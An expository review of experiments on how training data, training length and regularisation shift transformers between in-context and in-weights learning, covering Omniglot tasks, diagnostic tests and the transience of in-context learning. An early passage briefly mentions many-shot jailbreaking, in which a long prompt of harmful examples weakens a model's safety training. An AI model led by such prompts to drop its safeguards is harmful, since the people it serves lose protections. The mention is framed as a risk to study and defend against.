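# Steering models toward or away from in-context learning through data and training interventions

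## In-context and in-weights learning, and how tests tell them apart

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, can draw an answer from its weights or its context. The weights are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. The context is the input the model receives for the task at hand. In-weights learning (IWL) is answering from associations stored in the weights during training. In-context learning (ICL) is using information in the context to solve a task, without changing the weights.

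Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, illustrate the difference with the word *green*. A language model has probably memorised *green* as an adjective, and it relies on IWL if it uses that memory to classify the word. The surrounding words make *green* a noun in *The child sat on the main green*, so a model that classifies it as a noun there relies on ICL. If the word is invented, like *gluck* in *the gluck is wug*, the weights contain no useful information about it, and the model can only use its place in the sentence.

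Developers may want more ICL because language models often fail on words that they rarely or never met in training, and because anyone who sets a new task by example needs the model to follow the examples. But ICL also has risks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) notes that it makes a model's behaviour after a long context harder to anticipate, and a long prompt full of harmful examples can weaken a model's safety training (many-shot jailbreaking).

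Researchers have tried to move models toward or away from in-context learning by changing the training data, penalising or resetting weights, holding part of a network fixed while the rest trains, and fine-tuning finished models (training them further on new data). To judge any of these attempts, researchers need to measure whether a model relies on in-context or in-weights learning.

### The induction circuit

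A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A token has the same embedding in every sentence, so at this point the model has only in-weights information about it. A stack of layers then updates the numbers at each position. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head divides its attention among that position and the earlier ones, and copies in information from each in proportion to its share of the attention.

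Olsson and colleagues describe the induction circuit, a pair of heads in different layers that together carry out a simple form of ICL. Suppose a model has processed *The cat sat on the mat. The cat* and has to predict the next word.

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The position of *sat* now holds its own identity and also the fact that *cat* came before it.
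2. In the later layer, an induction head operates at the final *cat*. It attends to positions that carry the mark "preceded by *cat*", which here means the position of *sat*, and copies that token forward. The word *sat* becomes a more probable continuation.

The model then repeats the two steps to predict *on the mat*. A one-layer network cannot do this, because the match in step 2 depends on information that an earlier layer has already moved.

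The circuit completes A B … A with B, whatever A and B are, even if they never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues also propose a looser version, in which the circuit matches something similar to A and outputs something similar to B. A head of this kind could translate a sentence word by word. For small attention-only models, there is strong causal evidence, including from switching heads off, that the circuit accounts for most ICL. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that something else could confound it.

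The circuit is itself learned in training. The weights store the procedure of matching and copying, and the context supplies only the particular pair to copy, so ICL always depends on the weights. Conversely, according to Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, behaviour that looks like IWL may still make crude use of the context, for example through a general bias towards copying whatever labels appear there.

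### A task that either strategy can solve

In ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a model's answer came from its context or its weights. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced an artificial task that later controlled studies adopted. The task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each character is a class with a number as its label, and each drawing is an exemplar of its class. A training sequence consists of eight image–label pairs followed by a query image, whose label the network has to predict.

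Earlier experiments on learning from a few examples had reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so a network could learn them only from the context. Chan and colleagues kept each character's label fixed throughout training. They also made many sequences bursty, meaning that the context contains items of the same class as the query. In these sequences, the query's class and a second class each appear three times among the eight pairs, which prevents a network from succeeding by giving the most common label.

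On a bursty sequence, a network can use ICL by finding a drawing of the same character in the context and copying the label next to it. The induction circuit suits this task well. Each label's position picks up information about the drawing before it, the query matches one of those drawings, and the network copies the label. The match has to be loose because different people drew the exemplars. The network can also use IWL, because the character has had the same label throughout training. Since both strategies give the same answer, neither is the single correct one, and Chan and colleagues speak of a network's "bias" towards ICL or IWL.

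Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, made the task small enough to trace the circuits. Each context has two image–label pairs, one of which is always from the query's class, and their main network has two attention-only layers. They rotated and flipped the characters to get more classes, and trained on 12,800 classes.

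### Four tests

To find a trained network's bias, researchers test it on sequences for which the strategies give different answers. Chan and colleagues designed separate tests for ICL and IWL. The 2025 experiments also tested for a third strategy, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), a hybrid in which the network uses stored associations to choose among the labels in the context. CIWL requires the correct label to appear in the prompt, but it does not require an example of the query's character.

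Suppose the network learned in training that character X has label 24, Y has 25, A has 7 and B has 12. The query is X in every row.

| Test | Context | What the test removes | Answer scored as correct | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | X→0, Y→1 | The trained labels of X and Y | 0 | 1/2 |
| IWL | A→7, B→12 | All examples of X, and the label 24 | 24 | 1/12,800 |
| CIWL | A→24, B→12 | All examples of X, while the label 24 stays | 24 | 1/2 |
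| Flip | X→25, Y→24 | The agreement between context and training | 25 | 1/2 |

In the ICL test, nothing in the weights connects X with 0, so a network can beat chance only by using the pairs in its context. Chan and colleagues ran this test mostly on characters they had kept out of training; scores on familiar characters were only slightly higher. In the IWL test, the context contains nothing to copy, so the network can beat chance only by using what its weights store. The CIWL test includes the right label in the context but pairs it with the wrong character. ICL doesn't help because no example matches the query.

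The chance levels differ because the tests are scored differently. In the ICL, CIWL and Flip tests, the experimenters compare only the network's scores for the two labels in the context, so guessing gets half right. In the IWL test, the right label is absent from the context, and the network has to pick it from all the training labels, of which there were 12,800 in the 2025 experiments and usually 1,600 in those of Chan and colleagues.

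The Flip test uses a prompt whose labels contradict those from training. The network learned X→24 and Y→25 in training, but the prompt shows X→25 and Y→24, and the query is X. A network using ICL copies the label beside X in the context, 25. A network using IWL ignores the context and gives 24, the label from training. A network using CIWL also gives 24, because its stored association favours 24 and that label appears in the prompt, even though it is next to Y. An accuracy of 1 therefore means pure ICL, and an accuracy of 0 means the network always follows the stored association.

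The Flip test alone cannot separate IWL from CIWL, so the other tests are needed. In the ideal case, a network that uses only ICL scores 1 on the ICL and Flip tests and at chance on the CIWL and IWL tests. A network that uses only CIWL scores 1 on the CIWL test, 0 on Flip, and at chance on ICL and IWL. A network that uses only IWL gets the same scores, except that it scores 1 on the IWL test. A Flip score of one half could come from an even balance between two working strategies or from guessing, and the ICL and CIWL scores are needed to tell which.

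The extra tests changed the interpretation of earlier results. In 2023, Singh and colleagues had found that their networks did better on the IWL test when the right label was planted in the context. In the 2025 experiments, the small network scored 98.7% on the CIWL test after long training, while on the IWL test it reached only about 0.08% in an extended run, against a chance level of about 0.008%. The network had stored the associations but could hardly use them unless the label was in the context. It still showed some pure IWL, since with every attention head switched off, and so no access to the context, it ranked the right label above the wrong one 62% of the time. That route mattered little in normal operation, because removing it while leaving the heads on lowered the score by only two percentage points.

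### Why average accuracy does not reveal the strategy

ICL, IWL and CIWL all give the right answer on the training sequences, so a network can switch from one to another without losing accuracy. ICL can also fade with further training (transience) while the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, keeps falling, so the loss doesn't reveal the change either.

Average accuracy hides similar differences in language models, because it combines test items that have a closely related example in the prompt with items that don't. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on tasks such as translation, with a few solved examples in each training prompt, and compared ways of choosing those examples. Earlier comparisons had found modest differences in aggregate accuracy. Malu and colleagues instead sorted the test items by how closely the nearest example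 in the prompt resembled the input. Models fine-tuned with random examples gained little from a closely related one. Models fine-tuned with examples similar to the input used close matches, but in most settings were relatively weak when the prompt contained none.

A translation has no single right label, so Malu and colleagues had to measure the strategies by similarity:

- For IWL, they compare a model's output after random examples with its output after none. If the two are alike, the examples are making little difference.
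- For ICL, they place a paraphrase of the input among the examples, with the correct translation attached, and measure how far the output resembles the translations of the most relevant examples.
- For blind copying, they shuffle the translations so that none belongs to its sentence, and look for output that resembles a translation attached to something other than the paraphrase.

These probes separate in-context from in-weights learning less clearly than the Omniglot tests do. A model that produces the correct translation from its weights will also do well on the ICL probe, since the prompt shows that translation beside the paraphrase. The same model can appear to be copying on the shuffled prompt, because the correct translation is still present, paired with another sentence. Malu and colleagues treat the shuffled prompt as a stress test, since such prompts don't occur in training or in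 use. Changes in the three scores over training are probably more informative than any one score.

Even when an answer must come from the context, accuracy may not show how the model used that context. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a small invented grammar for each prompt. In one, *big* adds the ending *-or*, *one* adds *-um* and *many* adds *-nak*. The model sees that *big one zud* is *zud-or-um* and must then give the form for *big many wug*. Applying the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the endings of the nearest example gives *wug-or-um*. In most ordinary ICL tests, both procedures would give the same output. Here, six of the 17 models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Size does not explain the split, since Pythia-12B copies and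 the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applies the definitions. An intervention that makes a model rely more on its context could therefore strengthen copying without improving the model's ability to apply what the prompt defines.

### A weaker tendency and a lost ability

A low Flip score shows that the stored association usually overrides the context when the two conflict, but the network may still be able to learn from context. Measuring that ability requires the ICL test, in which the weights contain no competing answer. In the 2025 experiments, Singh and colleagues found ICL and CIWL in the same network from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences. Over that period, the Flip score fell as CIWL came to determine the answer in cases of conflict, although the network could still do ICL when nothing competed with it.

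The difference matters most to someone who wants less ICL. A developer may want a model to give less weight to harmful examples in a prompt but still learn new tasks from harmless ones. A lower score on a Flip-like test is consistent with that outcome, but also with a model that can no longer learn from examples at all.

The same caution applies to tests on language. Anand and colleagues swap nouns and adjectives, as in *The happy is dog*, and train a small classifier to read each word's part of speech from the model's internal representation. If the classifier labels *happy* an adjective, the stored association has outweighed the word's position. They test separately whether the model can use position at all by replacing the embeddings of both words with random numbers, so that the weights contain no information about either word's part of speech.

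## Experiments that change the content and order of the training data

Language models learn to use the examples in a prompt, although their training text is not designed to teach this. Chan and colleagues suspected that the statistics of the text were responsible. Rare words come in bursts, so a surname may appear many times on one page and then not again for thousands of pages. A few words are very common and most are rare. Many words have different meanings depending on the context. Chan and colleagues added these properties to the Omniglot task one at a time and measured the effect of each on ICL and IWL. They trained their standard network, a 12-layer transformer, for 500,000 steps, with three to five runs per condition.

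### Bursts and rare classes

The first experiment varied the share of bursty sequences. The remaining sequences contained characters drawn at random from the whole set. With 1,600 classes, the query's class appears in the context of only about one in 200 of these sequences, so the context is nearly always useless for predicting the query's label.

As the share of bursty sequences rose, ICL on new characters improved and IWL got worse. ICL improved because copying from the context lowers the training loss only if the context usually contains the right label. IWL got worse even though the stored labels would have been right on every sequence, bursty or not. A likely reason is that a network that already copies the right label makes few errors, and training changes the weights only in response to errors.

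Chan and colleagues then kept 90% of the sequences bursty and varied the number of classes. Increasing the number from 100 to 1,600 improved ICL and reduced IWL, and increasing it to 12,800 by adding rotated and flipped characters strengthened both effects. With more classes, each one appears less often, which would by itself slow memorisation. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the network with 1,600 classes was much slower to reach a given level of IWL even when compared at the same number of exposures to each class. Part of the difference may arise because more classes mean more associations to store in the same weights and more wrong answers to choose from in the IWL test.

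In the step to 12,800 classes, some characters look the same after a rotation or reflection, so one image can belong to two classes with different labels. This ambiguity can push the network to use the context, independently of the rarity of the classes.

Neither property was enough alone. The networks acquired ICL only when the data had both bursts and a large number of classes.

### Labels and images that vary

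To imitate words with several meanings, Chan and colleagues gave each character several possible labels. Each sequence used one of them throughout, chosen at random, much as a writer tends to use a word in one sense within a passage. ICL was stronger when characters had more labels. A network that relies on its weights can narrow the answer down to a few labels, but only the context shows which one applies. Chan and colleagues report no matching result for IWL, which would be awkward to score when a character has several correct labels.

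The extreme version of this manipulation gives every character a new label in every sequence, so that only ICL can solve the task. When Singh and colleagues trained the small two-layer network of the 2025 experiments on such data, the loss stayed on a plateau and the network struggled to learn at all. The same kind of network acquired ICL quickly from bursty sequences with fixed labels, where CIWL also works. Making CIWL ineffective is therefore not a reliable way to speed up ICL. Singh and colleagues argue that the two strategies share part of a circuit, which the network builds more easily when it can also use the stored labels.

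Chan and colleagues also varied how much the images within a class differ. Each class had a single image at the lowest level, a single image with fresh random pixel noise at each presentation at intermediate levels, and its full set of drawings at the highest level. To their surprise, more variation tended to strengthen ICL and weaken IWL. Variation makes both strategies harder, because the network has to recognise an unfamiliar drawing either way, but it hurt memorisation more. The benefit has a limit, since a network that cannot recognise two drawings as the same character cannot match them in the context.

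The 2025 experiments reproduced the effects of class count and variation at a much smaller scale. With 20 drawings per class, 12,800 classes were enough for ICL to outweigh CIWL for a time on the Flip test. With 1,600 classes, ICL was weaker and again temporary. When those 1,600 classes had only five drawings each, ICL did not appear, and the network developed some pure IWL. Singh and colleagues suggest that stored associations form too quickly on such data for ICL to develop. They later kept all 20 drawings per class across training but reduced variation within each context by including the query's exact drawing there, which made ICL last.

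### Skewed class frequencies

In all the manipulations so far, every class was equally common over training as a whole, and no network kept a high level of both ICL and IWL. Language models have both, so Chan and colleagues tried a Zipfian distribution, in which the probability of the class with rank *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α. When the exponent α is 0, all classes are equally common, and as it grows, the distribution becomes more skewed until a few classes make up most of the data.

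The experiments used 12,800 classes and 90% bursty sequences, and tested IWL separately on the ten most common classes and on all the others. The table shows the results alongside the most common classes' shares of the data, calculated from the formula.

| Exponent α | Share of the commonest class | Share of the ten commonest | ICL on new characters | IWL on the ten commonest | IWL on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
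| 0 | 0.008% | 0.08% | High | None | At chance |
| 1 | 10% | 29% | High | High | At chance |
| 3 | 83% | 99.6% | Lost | Below its peak | At chance |

With an exponent of 1, each of the ten most common characters appears often enough for the network to store its label. The other 12,790 characters make up about 71% of the data, and each is too rare to memorise, so the network still needs the context. With an exponent of 3, almost no rare characters remain to keep ICL useful. IWL also suffers, because three classes make up about 97% of the data and the network rarely sees the other seven that the test depends on.

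English word frequencies also follow an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and expect the best exponent to depend on the training regime. The two kinds of learning also coexist less fully than the table suggests. When the networks could choose among all their labels on the ICL test, instead of only the two in the context, those trained at exponent 1 did worse because they were less likely to answer with either label from the context. They still scored well above chance. The test was hard because its labels, 0 and 1, belonged to the two most common classes in training, and the networks had to override those associations. Chan and colleagues conclude that a network can process a sequence in both ways while its choice of which result to output remains uncertain.

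Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result when they repeated the experiment in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*. They trained standard transformers on the same task and found that, at an exponent of 1, both abilities stayed below the levels the networks could reach separately. They measured after 100,000 steps, whereas Chan and colleagues averaged over the last 100,000 of 500,000 steps, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

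Chen and colleagues also found that the balance between ICL and IWL depends on the network, even when the data stay the same. A 12-layer transformer showed more ICL and less IWL than a 4-layer one. Widening the output of the image encoder, which turns each drawing into numbers, from 64 values to 512 nearly removed ICL and greatly improved IWL, even though another layer reduced the output back to 64 values before it reached the transformer. They speculate that when a single image carries enough information to solve the task, the network tends not to use the context. Developers therefore can't assume that an exponent of 1 will suit their own network.

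### The same data in recurrent networks

Data that produced ICL in transformers did not produce it in every architecture. Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a running summary instead of attending back to earlier positions. They tested a plain recurrent network and an LSTM, a version designed to hold information for longer, on 1,600 classes with 90% bursty sequences. They trained each architecture 15 times at each of two depths, with different learning-rate settings.

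No recurrent network rose above chance on the ICL test. The transformers also matched or slightly beat them on IWL, so a preference for memorising doesn't explain the failure. The networks were only roughly matched in size, with about 831,000 parameters (adjustable weights) in the 12-layer transformer and about 628,000 in the 12-layer LSTM, but that difference seems too small to explain a complete failure. The result covers one task and one range of sizes, so it doesn't prove that recurrent networks are incapable of ICL.

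Architecture can also ease the conflict between in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL). Chen and colleagues built a modified transformer that encodes the context and the query separately and combines them only at the end. With its default settings, it scored 91% on ICL and 89% on IWL. Without random noise added to part of its output during training, its ICL score fell to 55%, barely above chance.

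### The number of tasks in training

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of tasks, rather than the number of characters as in the Omniglot experiments. They used a setting where the best possible answer can be calculated for comparison.

Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. A prompt contains up to 16 examples, each pairing an input **x**, also eight numbers, with an output *y* = **w**·**x** + noise. The network has to predict each output from the examples before it. Raventós and colleagues fixed a set of *M* tasks for training and drew new inputs and noise for every prompt. They tested the network on tasks from the training set and on new ones.

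There are two ideal procedures for this problem:

- The memorising procedure starts from a list of the *M* training tasks. It gives each task a weight proportional to exp(−*E*/2σ²), where *E* is the sum of the task's squared errors on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. It then predicts with the weighted average of the tasks. No procedure does better on the training tasks.
- Ridge regression has no list. It estimates **w** directly from the examples, as (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the inputs, y the outputs and I is the identity matrix. The σ² term pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few examples. No procedure does better on new tasks drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution as the training tasks.

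Both procedures use the context, but the memorising one uses it to choose among answers learned in training, so it is related to CIWL. Only ridge regression can learn a task that was not among the training tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorising procedure, performing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks increased further, both moved towards ridge regression, but the network did so much faster. At 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, the network matched ridge regression on new tasks.

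Raventós and colleagues found a threshold by holding the number of tasks fixed and training on more prompts per task. Below about 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384), more prompts per task made the network behave more like the memorising procedure. From 2¹⁵ tasks upwards, they made it behave more like ridge regression. This is surprising because memorising gives a lower training loss at any number of tasks. Above the threshold, the network is somewhat less accurate on its training tasks than if it had memorised them, but it can solve new ones.

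Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network above the threshold had not trained long enough to memorise. They trained a smaller network, whose threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, for four times as long, and the threshold did not move. Below it, the network first approached ridge regression and later turned back towards memorising, which resembles the transience of ICL in the Omniglot task. The time before this reversal grew with the number of tasks, roughly as *M*^0.47, until near the threshold the reversal no longer occurred. This is strong evidence of a change in how the network learns, but because training was finite, it does not prove that the network would never memorise.

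The number of tasks needed also depends on the problem and the network. When the hidden list grew from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time, from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶. This increase is slow compared with the growth of the space of possible tasks, which is exponential. Making the small network deeper or wider raised its threshold, perhaps because a larger network can memorise more tasks before it has to generalise. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold but made the network perform worse.

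Data quantity and diversity are not interchangeable for increasing ICL. Below the diversity threshold, adding prompts without adding tasks makes the network worse at learning new tasks.

### Repetition and the speed of learning

Diverse training data slows learning, and some repetition can reduce the delay. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly small transformers learn to find the relevant item in their context. In their recall task, the network sees a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and has to return the value paired with that key. The induction circuit solves this task exactly.

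The researchers repeated items in two ways. Within a context, they let the query's key appear several times, as in a bursty sequence. Across training, they made two particular tokens serve as the query more often than the rest. They then tested the networks on sequences with neither kind of repetition. Repetition within a context made the ability appear up to four times sooner, and repetition across training made it appear up to twice as soon.

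An untrained network spreads its attention almost evenly, so one relevant position among many has little influence on its output and provides only a weak training signal. That influence grows with the number of times the relevant item appears and shrinks as the context gets longer. The time to learn the task grew roughly as the 2.25th power of the number of pairs, so doubling the pairs made learning take almost five times as long.

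Too much repetition led the networks to learn a shortcut, returning the most frequent value in the context. This is usually right when the query's key appears twice or more, but it fails when nothing repeats. With heavy repetition, some of Zucchet and colleagues' networks began to improve on the test without repetition only late in training.

These results seem to conflict with the Omniglot results, where Chan and colleagues found that using fewer classes, which also repeats items across training, weakened ICL. The two tasks probably differ in what the network learns from repetition. An Omniglot character keeps its label, so each repetition strengthens a stored association that competes with ICL. In the recall task, the context defines the value, so repetition mainly gives the network more practice at finding it. Zucchet and colleagues measured how soon ICL appears when the task requires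 it, not whether a network uses ICL when it has an alternative. They suggest that bursts favour ICL over IWL because the induction circuit forms earlier, but the recall task does not test that competition. They also consider the advantage of low diversity temporary and diverse data better in the long run.

### Blocked and interleaved examples

The experiments so far changed the content of the training data. The order of the data can also matter, and psychologists have long studied how order affects human learning. In one study, people learned categories defined by a simple rule better when related examples were grouped in blocks, and learned categories without such a rule better when examples were mixed. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, asked whether the interaction between ICL and IWL could produce both effects in a single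 transformer.

The task has 64 items, each with two features that each take eight values, like the length and angle of a line. In the rule-like version, one feature decides the category. In the rotated version, the boundary between categories is diagonal, so the category depends on both features. The network receives 32 items as examples, either all of one category and then all of the other (blocked) or in random order (interleaved), and then classifies the remaining 32.

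A transformer with no earlier training could learn the task only through changes to its weights. It did better with interleaved items in both versions. With blocked items, training on the second category overwrote much of what the network had learned about the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Russin and colleagues then trained a new transformer on 12,000 categorisation tasks so that it could learn a new one from 32 examples in its context. With its weights frozen, it learned new rule-like tasks well but struggled with rotated ones, and it did better when the examples in the context came in blocks. However, all the training tasks had been rule-like and blocked, and further experiments traced the advantage of blocking to the blocked order of the training data. The preference for blocks was therefore learned from the data and is not built into ICL, and a developer could presumably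 train a different one.

When Russin and colleagues unfroze the weights, ICL affected how much they changed. On blocked, rule-like tasks, ICL gave nearly perfect answers, so there was little error to change the weights and they hardly moved. On rotated tasks, ICL failed, and the errors caused large weight changes. Interleaving was again the better order there, because blocked training led to forgetting.

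This supports the suggestion above that IWL falls on bursty data because successful ICL leaves few errors to learn from. Russin and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by randomly preventing the network from attending to examples in its context. When they did so more often, the network became worse at ICL and made more errors in training, and it then recalled the studied items better when they removed the context altogether.

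In the runs with unfrozen weights, "blocked" applied to both the order of examples inside the context and the order of the weight updates. Russin and colleagues changed the two together, so we can't tell from those runs how much each contributed. The runs with frozen weights isolate the effect of the order inside the context.

A second task gave similar results and showed a larger difference between what IWL and ICL can do. Each coloured animal had a position on a grid, where the colour set one coordinate and the type of animal set the other. The network was given nine of the 25 combinations and had to place the other 16. A network with only IWL learned the nine but failed on the new combinations, regardless of the order of the examples. A network first trained on many such tasks used ICL to place the new combinations almost perfectly when the examples came in blocks.

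The language models GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also solved this second task from nine examples in a prompt. They did better when the examples were blocked, and did poorly on a rotated version of the task. Although nobody designed their training text to favour blocks, Russin and colleagues speculate that ordinary writing does favour them, because readers often have to combine consecutive examples. The experiment changed the order of examples only in the prompt, so it gives no direct evidence about how the order of training text affects a language model.

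### Starting with data that only one strategy can solve

Singh and colleagues tested the order of whole training phases in their two-layer network. They first trained it only on sequences like those of the CIWL test, which ICL cannot solve. They saved copies of the network at various points in this phase and continued training each copy on ordinary bursty data, where both strategies work.

Copies of the network taken early in the first phase developed ICL, which later faded as CIWL took over. Those taken late in the phase kept using CIWL and never developed ICL. Every copy was trained on the same kind of data in the second phase, so the length of the first phase must have caused the difference. Bursty data promote ICL only in a network that has not already learned another good solution.

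The experiment also helps explain why few classes and few drawings prevented ICL in the same small network. Such data let the network store its associations early, which has much the same effect as a long first phase. The timing of the switch can prevent ICL but did not preserve it, since even the early switches produced only temporary ICL. The late copies showed no sign of ICL within the training that Singh and colleagues gave them, but a much longer second phase, or different data in it, might still produce it.

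### From controlled data to natural text

Because the experimenters built the data, they could change one property, hold most others constant and train the networks again. Any resulting difference in behavior is good evidence that the property caused it, in networks of this size. Some properties can't be fully separated, however. For example, increasing the number of classes also makes each class rarer.

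The size of an effect is much harder to carry over. "90% bursty" describes a corpus in which every sequence has eight pairs and a query, and ordinary text has no such unit. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to sort a text corpus into tasks and count them, so nobody can tell whether a given corpus is above or below a threshold. Even in small networks, the size of an effect depends on more than the data. Using a simpler task than recall, Zucchet and colleagues found that longer contexts slowed learning at a rate that depended on the architecture and on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates.

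Chen and colleagues also found that training data that produces ICL with drawings can fail to do so when only the inputs change. They replaced the Omniglot drawings with token embeddings from three Llama language models, grouped into classes, and kept 90% of sequences bursty and the Zipf exponent at 1. Standard transformers scored between 49% and 50% on the ICL test, where chance is 50%, and between 97% and 99% on IWL. This happened even though the embeddings varied more within a class than the drawings do, which had favoured ICL in the Omniglot experiments. A network that classifies groups of embeddings is very different from a language model, and language models trained on real text do learn in context. The experiments in this section give a developer reason to expect more ICL from a burstier or more varied corpus, but no estimate of how much more.

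## Experiments that change training length, regularisation and weight resetting

How much in-context learning (ICL) a dataset produces depends on when training stops. When Chan and colleagues ended their runs at 500,000 steps, the networks trained on the burstiest data were still improving at ICL. In 2023, Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 50 million steps and found that ICL peaked and then faded, even on the kind of data that had seemed to favour it.

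### The rise and fall of in-context learning

The main network in the 2023 experiment had 12 layers and trained on 1,600 Omniglot characters with 20 drawings each. Every training sequence was bursty, so the context always contained the correct label and the network could have solved each one by copying alone. Chan and colleagues had already seen ICL fade, but some of their training sequences were not bursty. Those sequences had no matching example to copy, so the network had to memorise.

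The network came to rely on its weights anyway. It answered the training sequences correctly and its training loss kept falling, but its ICL score dropped while its in-weights learning (IWL) score slowly rose. The loss can fall even at perfect accuracy because it equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the correct label. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the loss about tenfold. Singh and colleagues suggest that memorising labels allows a higher *p* because it doesn't require finding a match in the context, which is always slightly uncertain because attention spreads a little over irrelevant positions.

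Repeated sequences cannot explain the change, because there were about 10²⁷ possible training sequences and the network almost never received the same one twice. It did receive each drawing many times, always with the same label.

Researchers still disagree about why in-context learning is transient. Singh and colleagues (2025) attributed the transience to competition between strategies that share parts of a circuit, but *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports transience even in networks that never form induction heads. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains transience mathematically as underfitting, in which an early approximation of the memorising solution happens to work on new tasks.

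### Network size and data

Singh and colleagues looked for conditions under which ICL would last, and found that depth made no consistent difference. ICL declined at similar rates in shallower and deeper networks, and it peaked lower in an 18-layer network than in a 12-layer one.

Width, the length of the list of numbers held at each position, had a clearer effect. In wider networks, ICL peaked higher and declined more slowly. To find out why, the researchers trained networks of different widths on data that only one of the two strategies could solve. Extra width improved IWL but did not consistently improve ICL. Wider networks therefore probably keep their ICL for longer because the two strategies interfere less, not because ICL itself works better.

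Changes to the data also delayed the decline:

- More drawings per character raised the peak but made the decline steeper.
- More characters raised the peak and made the decline gentler. Singh and colleagues compared two datasets of 256,000 images each, and ICL was stronger and longer-lasting with 12,800 characters of 20 drawings than with 1,600 characters of 160.
- A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed the peak considerably and made the decline gentler. With an exponent of 2, ICL never appeared.

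None of these changes made ICL permanent. ICL was also temporary when Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with groups of token embeddings from the Llama language models. It peaked lower and faded sooner than with the drawings, and from one random starting point it never appeared. They needed 3,200 classes to get strong ICL, and 1,600 classes gave only a mild form. This may help explain why Chen, Wang and colleagues, who used only 1,200 classes of similar data, found no ICL in standard transformers.

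### Stopping early

The simplest intervention is to stop training while the network still has the desired abilities. On data with a Zipf exponent of 1, a network stopped at the right time showed in-context learning and some in-weights learning. In 2023, Singh and colleagues knew of no other effective way to get both abilities in one network.

Early stopping requires a test of ICL during training, and the choice of test affects when a developer stops. In a set of shorter runs, Singh and colleagues compared the standard ICL test with the Flip test, in which the context contradicts the trained labels. With 12,800 characters, the Flip score had already begun to fall while the ICL score showed no decline. A developer who monitored only the standard test would therefore notice the shift late. But stopping at the first drop in the Flip score might be too early for a developer who only needs a network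 that can still learn new labels.

Stopping early also gives up any other improvements from further training. This is a particular problem for small language models, which developers often train well past the point where more text is the most efficient use of computing power, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Singh and colleagues warn that such overtraining could erode ICL without anyone noticing. They knew of no documented case in a large language model, and suggest that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of natural text may postpone the decline. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that long training can also make language models perform worse after later fine-tuning. This is another reason not to choose the length of training by the loss alone, though it is not evidence about ICL.

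### Penalising large weights

Singh and colleagues also tried to change which strategy wins in the long run. L2 regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + λ Σ *w*ᵢ²

The sum runs over the network's weights *w*ᵢ (leaving out one type of normalising parameter), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two solutions predict equally well, the penalty favours the one with smaller weights.

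As Singh and colleagues increased λ, the decline of ICL became gentler and then disappeared, at least for as long as they trained. IWL became temporary instead, rising slightly and then fading. When λ exceeded about 0.0001, the penalty was too strong, and ICL became transient again while IWL never developed.

Their explanation is that the ICL solution needs smaller weights overall than the IWL solution. This is plausible, since one matching-and-copying procedure serves all 1,600 characters, while memorising requires a separate association for each. However, they inferred the difference from the effect of the penalty and did not measure the size of the two circuits.

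Singh and colleagues also applied the penalty to one type of layer at a time, and the results support the idea that it works by limiting memorisation. Penalising only the image encoder or only the feed-forward layers preserved ICL, but penalising only the attention layers did not. Earlier research had identified the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, as a store of facts in language models.

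With L2 regularisation, the network keeps little or no IWL, so the method suits developers who want a network to depend on its context and don't need it to retain information from its training data.

The penalty does not favour ICL on all data, either. Chen, Wang and colleagues used it in much shorter runs of 100,000 steps. With 90% bursty sequences and equally common characters, the ICL score was 64%, compared with 73% without the penalty. With only 10% bursty sequences, ICL stayed near chance and the IWL score rose from about 52% to 99%. Copying cannot solve most sequences in the second dataset, so a penalty could hardly favour it. For the first dataset, Chen, Wang and colleagues note that regularisation may take effect only after around 10 million steps.

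Language-model developers already use weight decay, a closely related method that shrinks the weights a little at each step. In models with about a billion parameters, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that stronger weight decay narrowed the gap between loss on training text and loss on new text, which means the models fitted the particulars of their training text less closely. The narrower gap does not show whether they also relied more on their context.

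### In-context learning with unfamiliar tokens

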